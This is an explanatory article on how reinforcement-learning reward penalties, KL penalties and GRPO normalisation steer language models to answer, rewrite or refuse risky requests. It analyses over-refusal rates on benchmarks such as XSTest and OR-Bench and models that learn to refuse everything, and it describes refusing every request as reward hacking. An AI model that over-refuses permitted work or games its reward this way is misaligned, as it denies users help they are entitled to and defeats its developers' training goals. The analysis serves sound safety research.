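# How Reward Penalties Lead Language Models to Answer, Rewrite or Refuse

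## What does it mean to train a model to answer, rewrite or refuse?

A large language model writes text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of its input and sampling from them. Before releasing a model, developers usually train it further so that it follows instructions and withholds content that could help someone do serious harm. Part of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each of the model's replies a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more common. When a request carries some risk, the design of the reward largely determines whether the model gives the user what they asked for, gives a safer version, or refuses.

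Requests range from harmless to plainly forbidden. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program, though the wording sounds violent. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, a set of test questions, around this kind of misleading wording. A user who asks what current, battery and wiring will reliably ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away may be preparing a fireworks display or an attack. This question is the leading example in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) of a dual-use prompt, a request with unclear intent that may serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A user who asks how to make a bomb wants something that the content policy, the developer's written rules on what the model may produce, plainly forbids.

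### The three actions

A model answers when it fulfils the request as asked, for instance by giving the command that stops a Python process. It refuses when it declines the request. A hard refusal offers nothing else, and is typically worded like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A model rewrites when it replaces the request, or a draft reply to it, with a safer version that keeps as much of the original's usefulness as possible.

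The fireworks question shows why developers want the middle option. OpenAI trained its model o3 either to comply or to refuse, and o3 answered the question with full technical figures. When Yuan and colleagues reworded the question to open with a blunter demand to be told how to light the charge from a distance, o3 gave a hard refusal, although the information requested was the same. OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently. Given the original wording, GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

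A separate model can rewrite a request before it reaches the main model. In *IntentionReasoner*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs, to sort each request into one of four classes, from completely harmless to completely harmful. The guard rejects only completely harmful requests. If a request is borderline and leans towards harm, the guard removes the harmful part and passes the new wording to the main model. The fireworks question, for example, might become a question about how licensed operators choose certified firing equipment.

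A second model can also work on the reply. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Meta in which a feedback model reads the main model's draft. If the draft is unsafe or needlessly refuses, the feedback model sends back a written comment and the main model tries again. The feedback model would send back a draft that refused to explain how to kill a Python process, as well as one that contained bomb instructions. Alternatively, the main model can work alone and write a safe completion, which gives the permitted part of what the user asked for and withholds the rest, as GPT-5 did.

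Each arrangement has a drawback. A developer can put a guard in front of any model without changing the model, but the user may receive an answer to a question they did not quite ask. Revising a draft requires generating text twice, and safe completion requires retraining the main model.

Researchers draw the line between rewriting and refusing in different places. Röttger and colleagues count a reply that only offers alternatives as a full refusal. On the four-point helpfulness scale of Yuan and colleagues, a hard refusal scores 1, while concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal score 3. A reply that only offers such alternatives can therefore count as a refusal in one study and still score 3 for helpfulness in the other.

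### How reinforcement learning changes the replies

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given input. In each round of training, the program takes a prompt, such as the fireworks question, and samples several replies from the current model. A judge, which may be another model or a fixed rule, scores each reply. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

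Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the model produces four replies to the fireworks question. The judge gives 0 to the reply with full specifications, 0.8 to each of two safe completions, and 0.2 to a hard refusal. The average is 0.45. A common method subtracts this average from each score and divides by the standard deviation of the group, here about 0.36:

advantage of a reply = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

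The advantages are about −1.3 for the specifications, +1.0 for each safe completion and −0.7 for the refusal. Training makes the refusal less likely, even though it was entirely safe and earned a positive score, because the safe completions scored higher. Only differences between replies to the same prompt matter here, so adding half a point to all four scores would not change the advantages.

The model therefore learns nothing from a prompt when every reply to it earns the same score. A model that always gives a hard refusal to the fireworks question never produces a safe completion for the judge to reward. This is one reason to begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples. Yuan and colleagues use that stage to teach direct answers, safe completions and refusals that offer alternatives. Shen and colleagues prepared about 163,000 annotated requests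 for their guard model before applying any reward.

Two algorithms recur in this literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips each update to remove any benefit from changing an output's probability too much in one step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that replaces the separate network for estimating expected reward with the average score of a group of replies.

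Training on the score alone can carry a model a long way from where it began, including into odd text that happens to please the judge. The usual brake is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically a copy saved before this stage of training. The program then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

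where β sets the strength of the brake. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO training of language models traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In both cases the penalty makes the model's starting habits persist. If the reference model answers nearly everything, each shift towards refusal has a price, and the reward has to outweigh it. Not everyone keeps the term. Shen and colleagues left it out for their guard model, as did *AgentMath* (2025) for mathematical reasoning, in both cases to let the training explore more widely.

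### Two errors, and rewards that count only one

A model that handles risky requests can go wrong in two ways. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, such as the Python question. Unsafe compliance is giving content that the content policy forbids, such as the bomb instructions. The fireworks question is harder to classify. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer exists. By that definition, a hard refusal of the fireworks question may well qualify, since general guidance on certified equipment is safe to give.

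If a reward counts only one of these errors, a useless model can get the highest score. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests are harmless and 100 ask for bomb instructions, and the reward subtracts one point for each unsafe compliance and ignores everything else. A model that refuses all 1,000 requests scores 0, the highest possible total, and so does a flawless model. A careful model that answers nearly all the harmless requests but complies with two harmful ones scores −2, so training would favour the model that refuses everything. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* notes that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything".

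The opposite reward, which subtracts one point per over-refusal and nothing for harmful answers, fails in the same way. A model that answers everything scores 0 even though it gives out 100 sets of bomb instructions, while the careful model scores −5 if it wrongly refuses five harmless requests.

If both kinds of error lose one point each, refusing everything scores −900, answering everything scores −100 and the careful model scores −7. The careful model now scores best, but answering everything still scores far better than refusing everything because harmful requests are rare in the sample. If each unsafe compliance lost nine points instead, the two useless policies would tie. The relative size of the penalties therefore matters as much as the decision to count both errors, and it determines the break-even probability, the chance of harm at which two actions have the same expected reward.

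Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the designer wanted. Refusing every request under a safety-only reward is about the simplest case. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward.

### Measuring over-refusal and unsafe compliance

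XSTest contains 250 safe questions of ten kinds, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence inside video games. Röttger and colleagues added 200 unsafe questions by making small edits to the safe ones, so that a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. Without the unsafe questions, a model that complied with everything would score perfectly. They labelled the replies by hand and separated full refusals from partial ones, which mix refusing with complying.

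| Model tested in 2023 | Safe questions refused, fully + partly (%) | Unsafe questions refused, fully + partly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38 + 21.6 | 99.5 + 0.5 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14 + 15.6 | 97.5 + 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 + 0.8 | 23.5 + 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 + 9.2 | 87.5 + 9 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 + 2 | 97.5 + 2 |

Adding a safety instruction to Mistral 7B's system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message, made it answer fewer unsafe questions but refuse more safe ones. Röttger and colleagues suspect that the over-refusing models reacted to single words such as "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. Their test is now too easy to distinguish between strong models. Cui and colleagues report that Llama-3-70b answers nearly all of its safe questions properly.

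Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench to be larger and harder. They had a lightly restricted model write harmful prompts and then turn each into several harmless ones that still resembled the original. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts to detect models that accept everything. Across 32 models, rankings by refusal of toxic prompts and by refusal of safe ones had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most developers seem to have accepted over-refusal in exchange for safety. By contrast, GPT-3.5-turbo's refusals on the hard subset fell from 57.4% to 12.7% between two releases, but the later release refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. Refusal rates on the hard subset are higher than ordinary users would see, since Cui and colleagues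 chose prompts that models had already refused.

To measure unsafe compliance, researchers give the model harmful prompts, have a judge label each reply, and report the share that is unsafe. AdvBench is a widely used set of such prompts, and WildJailbreak also includes prompts that disguise their harmful aim. Judges can make mistakes, both here and in measuring refusals of safe prompts. Röttger and colleagues tried a rule that counted certain opening phrases as refusals, and it wrongly flagged a reply that began with condolences for a dead hamster. When they used GPT-4 as a judge, it found partial refusals in 5.6% of Llama 2's replies to safe questions, while human annotators found them in 21.6%. Training also uses automatic judges, and a judge that misses partial refusals cannot give them the right penalty.

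Developers now often publish both error rates. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's own figures, reports that the model replied harmlessly to 99.78% of harmful requests and refused 0.23% of benign ones. These rates depend heavily on the prompts. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of biology research prompts, the later Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of trials in the benign group, although that group held only twelve prompts, each run five times.

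Refusals in a finished product may also come from classifiers around the model rather than from the trained policy. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, four Claude models refused between 41% and 80% of the items, and Anthropic's system attributed nearly all of these refusals to restrictions on cyber content. Anthropic says the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1, one of the four, will continue to block some benign or borderline uses out of caution. A refusal rate measured from outside combines the effects of such filters and the reward, so a researcher who wants to measure the reward's effect alone has to test the model without the filters.

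## How do penalties decide which action the model takes?

When the reward penalizes both kinds of error and nobody can tell whether a request is harmful, as with the fireworks question, the model's best action depends on the chance of harm, four amounts in the reward and two properties of the rewrite.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| p | probability that the request is harmful | varies |
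| h | reward for helping with a harmless request | 1 |
| c_u | penalty for unsafe compliance | 4 |
| c_r | penalty for over-refusal | 0.5 |
| c_w | penalty for rewriting, due on every rewrite | 0.1 |
| a | share of the helpfulness that a rewrite keeps | 0.7 |
| r | share of the harm that a rewrite leaves | 0.1 |

The example values do not describe a real system. The model cannot always tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and p is the share of harmful prompts among those it treats alike. The value p does not appear in the training program, where each prompt has a fixed label, harmful or harmless.

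### The expected reward of each action

Answering earns h if the request is harmless and loses c_u if it is harmful. A rewrite earns a reduced helpfulness reward, risks a reduced harm penalty, and always costs c_w. Refusing costs c_r if the request was harmless and nothing if it was harmful. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives:

answer: (1 − p)·h − p·c_u

rewrite: (1 − p)·a·h − p·r·c_u − c_w

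refuse: −(1 − p)·c_r

With the example values and some guessed probabilities of harm, the three requests from earlier come out as follows.

| Request | p | Answer | Rewrite | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a Python process | 0.02 | **0.90** | 0.58 | −0.49 |
| Igniting a charge from 25 metres | 0.40 | −1.00 | **0.16** | −0.30 |
| Making a bomb | 0.95 | −3.75 | −0.45 | **−0.03** |

To find where the best action changes, set two expected rewards equal. Answering and rewriting tie when

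(1 − p)·h(1 − a) + c_w = p·c_u(1 − r)

The left side is what a rewrite costs, namely the lost helpfulness and the charge for rewriting. The right side is the harm penalty it avoids. Solving for p gives the first break-even probability:

p (answer/rewrite) = [h(1 − a) + c_w] / [h(1 − a) + c_u(1 − r)]

Rewriting and refusing tie when (1 − p)(a·h + c_r) = p·r·c_u + c_w, which gives the second:

p (rewrite/refuse) = [a·h + c_r − c_w] / [a·h + c_r + r·c_u]

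In the example, the two thresholds are 0.4/3.9 (about 10%) and 1.1/1.6 (about 69%). The best policy is to answer below 10%, rewrite between 10% and 69%, and refuse above 69%.

A model that can only answer or refuse switches from answering to refusing when the chance of harm passes (h + c_r)/(h + c_r + c_u), which is 1.5/5.5, or about 27%. If the model can also rewrite, it gives a safer answer to requests with a 10% to 27% chance of harm, which it would otherwise have answered in full. It also gives some help with requests between 27% and 69%, which it would otherwise have refused.

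The rewriting band narrows as c_w rises. It vanishes when rewriting only just ties with the other two actions at their own switch, at

c_w = c_u·[a·h + c_r − r(h + c_r)] / (h + c_r + c_u)

or about 0.76 in the example. That is more than the 0.7 a rewrite of a harmless request earns for helpfulness, so rewriting can remain the best action even where it loses points on every request, provided that refusing and answering lose more.

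### Changing one number at a time

| Change to the example | Answer/rewrite switch | Rewrite/refuse switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 69% |
| c_u from 4 to 40 | 1% | 21% |
| c_r from 0.5 to 1.5 | 10% | 81% |
| c_w from 0.1 to 0.4 | 18% | 50% |
| a from 0.7 to 0.4 | 17% | 62% |
| r from 0.1 to 0.3 | 13% | 46% |
| h from 1 to 2 | 17% | 78% |

Raising the over-refusal penalty, c_r, does not move the first switch, because c_r is not in either of the two rewards that are equal there. So it will not help a developer whose model rewrites too many harmless questions. Raising c_w would help, but it would also turn some rewrites into refusals.

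The second switch, from rewriting to refusing, is very sensitive to r, the harm that remains after a rewrite. If rewrites removed all harm, refusing would be the best choice only when the chance of harm was above 92%. If rewrites also carried no penalty of their own, refusing would never be the best choice. The tenfold c_u might suit a topic such as pathogens, where a developer wants the model to refuse at a much lower chance of harm.

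The mix of training prompts also affects which action the model learns to take, because it changes p. Suppose one request in ten is harmful in ordinary use, but a developer trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts of the same kinds. The odds of harm then rise ninefold for every kind of request. A question with a 5% chance of harm in ordinary use has a 32% chance in training, so the model learns to rewrite when it should answer. Real training sets can be nearly this balanced. Shen and colleagues, for example, used about 10,000 safety-critical prompts and 14,000 benign ones to train their guard model with reinforcement learning.

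### Chow's rule for classifiers that may abstain

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for the two-action version of this calculation, in which a pattern-recognition system either classifies an input or rejects it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates this rule as abstaining when the expected penalty for predicting exceeds the fixed penalty for abstaining.

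*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a language model answering factual questions. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and abstaining earns 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Replacing "correct" with "harmless" gives the answer/refuse switch for h = 1, c_u = λ and c_r = 0. With a penalty of 4, answering is the better choice only when the model is more than 80% confident that the request is harmless.

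Some designers prefer to reward abstaining. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows that a fixed reward ρ raises the confidence required to answer to (λ + ρ)/(1 + λ), where λ is the error penalty, just as a larger penalty would. When the penalty is 4, a reward of 0.2 for every refusal raises this threshold as much as increasing the penalty to 5.25. Even with no error penalty, the reward makes refusing worthwhile whenever confidence is below ρ.

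Chow's rule assumes that the decision-maker knows the probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule stops being optimal when the estimates contain errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) similarly cautions that the score gives a language model an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its own chance of success. A well-chosen c_u therefore cannot make up for a model's misjudgments about which requests are dangerous.

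Models also don't reliably apply the rule when a prompt only states the payoffs. *I-CALM* (2026) gave GPT-5 mini factual questions with stated rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. The model got 41.8% of the questions it answered wrong. Raising the stated penalty to 100 should have raised the confidence needed to answer from 70% to over 99%, but the error rate was 42.5%. Raising the stated reward for abstaining to 40 had more effect, lowering the error rate to 28.5%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews earlier work that used reinforcement learning with the threshold written in the prompt, and reports that the models' decisions were also insensitive to the threshold. These results concern missing knowledge rather than safety, but they are a reason to treat the break-even formulas as describing what the reward favours and to check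 separately what the model has learned.

### Why an action penalty changes the best policy

Some changes to a reward don't affect which action is best. Adding the same amount to all three expected rewards leaves both switch points where they are, and so does doubling h and all three penalties together.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a further harmless change for tasks with many steps. They studied reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. A designer can give every state s a value Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following amount for each step from s to the next state s′:

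F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the agent loses on leaving a high-potential state whatever it gained by entering, so it gains nothing by going round in a loop. The optimal policy stays the same for any choice of Φ. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task. Klassen's lecture slides on this result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), include the case of an agent that learned to drive in circles. An agent can gain reward from such loops when it is rewarded for approaching the goal and loses nothing for moving away. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

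For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. If Φ is zero for every finished reply and γ = 1, the added terms sum to −Φ(prompt), whether the reply is a refusal or a full answer. Potential-based shaping can therefore speed up learning without favouring either. An over-refusal penalty subtracts c_r from the reward for only one kind of finished reply, so no such potential can reproduce it. In the example, raising c_r from 0 to 0.5 moves the switch between rewriting and refusing from 55% to 69%. If a developer adds a small refusal penalty just to get training started and then leaves it in, it changes which policy is best.

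### With a KL penalty, the reward shifts the odds

The break-even rule describes a policy that always takes the best action. A KL penalty changes the optimum. Write π₀(y) for the starting probability of action y, π(y) for the new one, and R(y) for its expected reward. The program maximises

Σ π(y)·R(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing. This requires R(y) − β·log[π(y)/π₀(y)] to be the same for every action, and rearranging gives

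π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

The odds between any two actions are therefore their starting odds multiplied by exp(reward difference/β). Che and colleagues derive that, for a policy with two actions and a separate parameter for each prompt, the log-odds of answering settle at their starting value plus 1/β times the expected gain from answering.

Suppose that, for the fireworks question at p = 0.40, the starting model answers 90% of the time, rewrites 5% of the time, and refuses 5% of the time.

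| Strength of the KL penalty | Answer (%) | Rewrite (%) | Refuse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| β = 1 | 77.6 | 13.7 | 8.7 |
| β = 0.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 | 12.6 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.02 | 99.0 | 1.0 |

Rewriting is the best action throughout, but with a strong KL penalty the model still mostly answers. Refusing has a negative expected reward, but refusals become more common at first because answering has an even lower one.

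A finite penalty makes an action less likely but never impossible. For example, if the starting model answers a plainly harmful request 99% of the time and otherwise refuses, a penalty of 4 at β = 0.5 divides the odds of answering by e⁸, or about 3,000. The model still answers about 3% of the time. No reward can make the model take an action whose starting probability is zero.

The starting model's habits also affect the value of p at which the model switches between actions. In the example, the reward for answering exceeds the reward for rewriting by 0.4 − 3.9p, so the two rewards are equal at about p = 10%. If the starting model answers 18 times as often as it rewrites, the two actions become equally likely only when the reward for rewriting is higher by β·log 18. That happens at p = 14% when β = 0.05 and at p = 47% when β = 0.5. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range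 for β, which would keep this shift small for rewards of this size. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so β has to be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that GRPO combines the reward and the starting policy differently, so the exponential formula does not apply exactly. As the policy concentrates on one output, rewards within a group vary less, and the KL penalty has less weight relative to the reward.

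The formula also assumes that training can adjust the replies to each prompt separately. In a real model, training on one prompt changes the replies to others, and Che and colleagues show that the KL penalty may then fail to keep the model close to its starting point. In their analysis, the reward's effect on the choice between answering and refusing and the KL penalty's opposing effect both contain the factor π(1 − π), where π is the probability of answering, so both weaken as π approaches zero. If answering every question would lose points on average and the questions share one bounded internal signal, the model drifts towards refusing everything, including questions where answering would earn points on average. The average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like progress. In their test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions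 within ten updates, although it could demonstrably still solve them. In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters later began answering again.

The experiments used factual questions, so applying the result to safety is an inference. In the two-action example, answering every prompt does worse than refusing every prompt once more than 27% of the training prompts are harmful. A training set with 10,000 harmful prompts out of 24,000 (about 42%) would be well above that threshold.

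### How GRPO can cancel the size of a penalty

When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the division can remove the designer's penalties from the calculation.

Consider a prompt with a harmful label and a model that only answers or refuses. Out of eight replies, two answer and lose 4 points each, and six refuse and score 0. The mean is −1 and the standard deviation 1.73, so the advantages are −1.73 for each answer and +0.58 for each refusal. With a penalty of 40 the mean becomes −10 and the standard deviation 17.3, and the advantages are again −1.73 and +0.58. In general, if k of G replies answer,

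advantage of an answer = −√((G − k)/k)

advantage of a refusal = +√(k/(G − k))

and c_u appears in neither. On a harmless prompt with the same split, the same two numbers appear with their signs reversed, whatever h and c_r are.

Suppose the model cannot tell a set of prompts apart, and a share p of them are harmful. Each harmful prompt pushes the model away from answering as hard as each harmless one pushes it towards answering, so the net push towards answering is proportional to (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Training therefore favours answering whenever p is below 1/2. The designer chose penalties meant to make the model stop answering at a 27% chance of harm, but the program trains it to answer requests with a 40% chance.

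*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for rewards of 0 and 1, the size of the update depends only on how evenly the group splits between the two. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that rescaling rewards or adding a constant leaves the advantages unchanged, which extends the result to any two reward values. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that multiplying a two-valued reward by a different factor for each prompt also leaves the advantages unchanged. Under these conditions, making the penalty ten times larger for pathogen questions than for lock-picking questions would therefore have no effect.

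In the closest experiment, which is on forecasting, *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. As with safety labels, each question had one recorded outcome, shared by all the replies in its group. In a synthetic test, GRPO pushed the stated probability to the lowest available value whenever the true probability was below one half, and to the highest whenever it was above. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards fixed this, and the average calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.239 to 0.002. For the language model Qwen3-4B, trained on results from gene-editing experiments, the same change reduced the error from 0.292 to 0.036. Accuracy hardly changed in either test, because it depends only on which side of one half a prediction falls.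 A developer who checks only how often a safety model matches the majority label could therefore miss the same fault.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to more than two outcomes. With large groups, the division has the same effect as first dividing each outcome's probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome. In the answer/refuse example, the spread is proportional to 4 under a harmful label and 1.5 under a harmless one. A true 50% probability of a harmful label therefore counts as (0.5/4)/(0.5/4 + 0.5/1.5), or 27%, which is the probability at which the reward itself switches between favoring answering and favoring refusing.

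Under these conditions, the number of prompts determines where the model switches actions, instead of the penalties. Each prompt has the same influence, so a designer who wants the switch at 27% would have to include harmful prompts about 2.7 times as often, which is the ratio of c_u to h + c_r.

### When the penalties survive

If a group contains three or more different rewards, the division preserves their relative spacing. In the three-action example, a harmful prompt gives −4 for answering, −0.5 for rewriting and 0 for refusing, so the rewrite remains much closer to the refusal than to the answer. But the division still removes the overall scale. For large groups in which each action is equally common, it moves the switches from 10% and 69% to about 24% and 86%. Without the division, doubling c_u should lower them to 5% and 55%. With it, they end up at 24% and 87%, so doubling the penalty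 has almost no effect.

Very small groups also lose the spacing between rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in groups of two the division keeps only the sign of their difference, so each comparison shows which action did better but not by how much. In the example, answering would then be favoured below one half and refusing above it, and rewriting would never be favoured.

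The same thing can happen in large groups when one action is rare. In Che and colleagues' setting, a prompt can produce both correct and wrong answers, so a group may contain three reward values, and the threshold stays where the designer set it while answers are common. Once the model abstains so often that a group rarely contains more than one answer, that answer gets an advantage of ±√(G − 1) regardless of the penalty, and the threshold moves to one half. For λ = 4.5, training then rewards answering at any confidence between 50% and 82%, even though answering in that range has a lower expected score than abstaining.

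Additional reward terms also break the exact cancellation, but they have side effects. *TIAR* (2026) describes how changing the reward for abstaining shifts the group's mean and standard deviation, and with them the advantages of correct and wrong answers. When *TIAR* made this reward larger for hard questions, the signal for the few correct answers weakened and accuracy fell by 0.76%. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines groups in which every attempt at a task fails. The main reward is then equal for all of them, and dividing by the standard deviation scales a tiny secondary term up to full size, whatever its coefficient. By the same arithmetic, if all eight replies refuse a bomb request, a small bonus for brevity would determine the entire update. Shen and colleagues add up five reward terms and keep the division, so the exact two-value result doesn't apply to their guard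 model, but its training is open to these distortions.

The direct remedy is to subtract the mean without the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. The net push towards answering then becomes proportional to (1 − p)(h + c_r) − p·c_u, and the switch returns to 27%. PPO also preserves the gap, because it compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses PPO to reward a model for refusing harmful prompts and penalise it for refusing benign ones, though it standardises the separate helpfulness score within each group.

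*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that the division helps when rewards are reliable but hurts when they are noisy and close together, because it then magnifies the noise. In its experiments, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of open-ended writing and made little difference in mathematics, where every reward was 0 or 1. For a safety reward, the decisive reason to remove the division is that a designer who doubles c_u with it in place may see almost no change in what the model does.

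## What do rewards that score refusals directly produce?

A designer can label each training prompt in advance, either as harmful or harmless or with the kind of reply it should get, to avoid estimating the chance of harm during training. The reward then adds or subtracts points depending on whether the model refuses. OpenAI published an early, detailed design of this kind.

### From a written policy to a score

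OpenAI normally trained a reward model, a model that predicts which of two replies people would prefer, on comparisons made by human annotators. Gaps in the annotators' safety instructions led to errors in the reward. For example, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm preferred those that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. Correcting such a mistake often meant collecting new data. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) replaced these comparisons with rules that a language model checks during training.

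Their policy assigns each request one of three response types. Requests for criminal advice, such as help with malware, get a hard refusal. Users who want to harm themselves get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their emotional state but declines to describe methods. The model should comply with everything else, including requests to classify or summarise text about harmful subjects. The policy has no separate type for rewrites.

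The rules consist of propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply. Examples are that it contains a short apology, that it criticises the user's morals, or that it responds to at least part of the request. A grader model reads the prompt and the reply, and the probability it gives to the word "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1. Further numbers combine several propositions and give the probability that the reply belongs to one of five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, wrong but free of forbidden content, illogical, or containing forbidden content. The total reward is

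total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where the φs are these numbers, the ws are their weights, and the helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained without any unsafe requests. N is 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with the forbidden content. They then chose the weights that minimise, on average over all pairs of better and worse replies,

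max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse reply − total reward of the better reply)

The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point, so the size of each penalty depends on the helpfulness model. If that model scores bomb instructions three points above a refusal, the rules have to contribute at least four points in the other direction. The method enforces a ranking without accounting for how bad each error is. A recipe for a pathogen and a hateful joke both have to score at least one point below the ideal refusal, and a developer who wants a larger penalty for the pathogen has to add it separately.

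The grader has to be accurate. On 518 hand-labelled replies, the largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8%. Models trained with smaller graders were about as safe but refused more harmless requests.

### Rules compared with human ratings

Mu and colleagues compared three large models trained with PPO. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from safety data in which experienced annotators had rated four replies per prompt from 1 to 7. The third used the rules. Members of the research team then judged the replies without knowing which model had written them.

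| Training | Replies without forbidden content (%) | Harmless prompts not refused (%) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights a point of safety and a point of over-refusal about equally. The rule-trained model scores 12.3 points higher on harmless prompts than the model trained on human ratings, and 2.7 points lower on safety. A developer who thinks a point of unsafe replies is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a point of over-refusal would prefer the model trained on human ratings. The difference in safety was clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On these prompts, the rule-trained model gave forbidden content about 4% of the time, compared with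 0.2% for the model trained on human ratings and 31% for the helpfulness-only model.

The human ratings had to be corrected before they could serve as a fair baseline, because the first model trained on them refused every harmless prompt in the test set. The annotators had produced three times as many highly ranked refusals as badly ranked ones, and the reward model trained on these rankings scored a refusal of a harmless prompt almost as high as a helpful answer. Safety data made up only 1% of its training data. Mu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding handwritten refusals as bad examples for harmless prompts. A rule that directly penalises such refusals does not depend on the balance between highly and badly ranked refusals in the data.

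They also tried setting the weights by hand: 1 for an ideal reply, 1/3 for one with stylistic flaws, −1/3 for a wrong or illogical one, and −1 for forbidden content. In one run they multiplied all four weights by ten.

| Weights, medium-sized model | Replies without forbidden content (%) | Harmless prompts not refused (%) | Refusals in the ideal style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 |
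| Set by hand | 96.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6 | 87.7 | 67.5 |

Scaling up the weights made the model safer, more likely to refuse, and much better at wording its refusals. The wording presumably improved because the smaller weights could not outweigh the helpfulness model's scoring of style. The scale of the penalties matters because the helpfulness score stays the same size and because PPO, unlike GRPO, does not divide out the scale.

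Rules can also correct a reward model that is too cautious. When Mu and colleagues added rules to the reward model trained on human ratings, the medium-sized model's refusal rate on harmless prompts fell by 16 percentage points, and its safety score fell by about 3 points.

### Rewarding answers to harmless prompts

AlphaAlign, the PPO-based design by Zhang and colleagues, has no response types or graded propositions. Each prompt has one label, harmful or harmless, and the model must write its safety reasoning and then its answer, each between set tags. The reward is

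harmful prompt: r_f·(correct format) + r_a·(refusal)

harmless prompt: r_f·(correct format) − r_a·(refusal) + bonus

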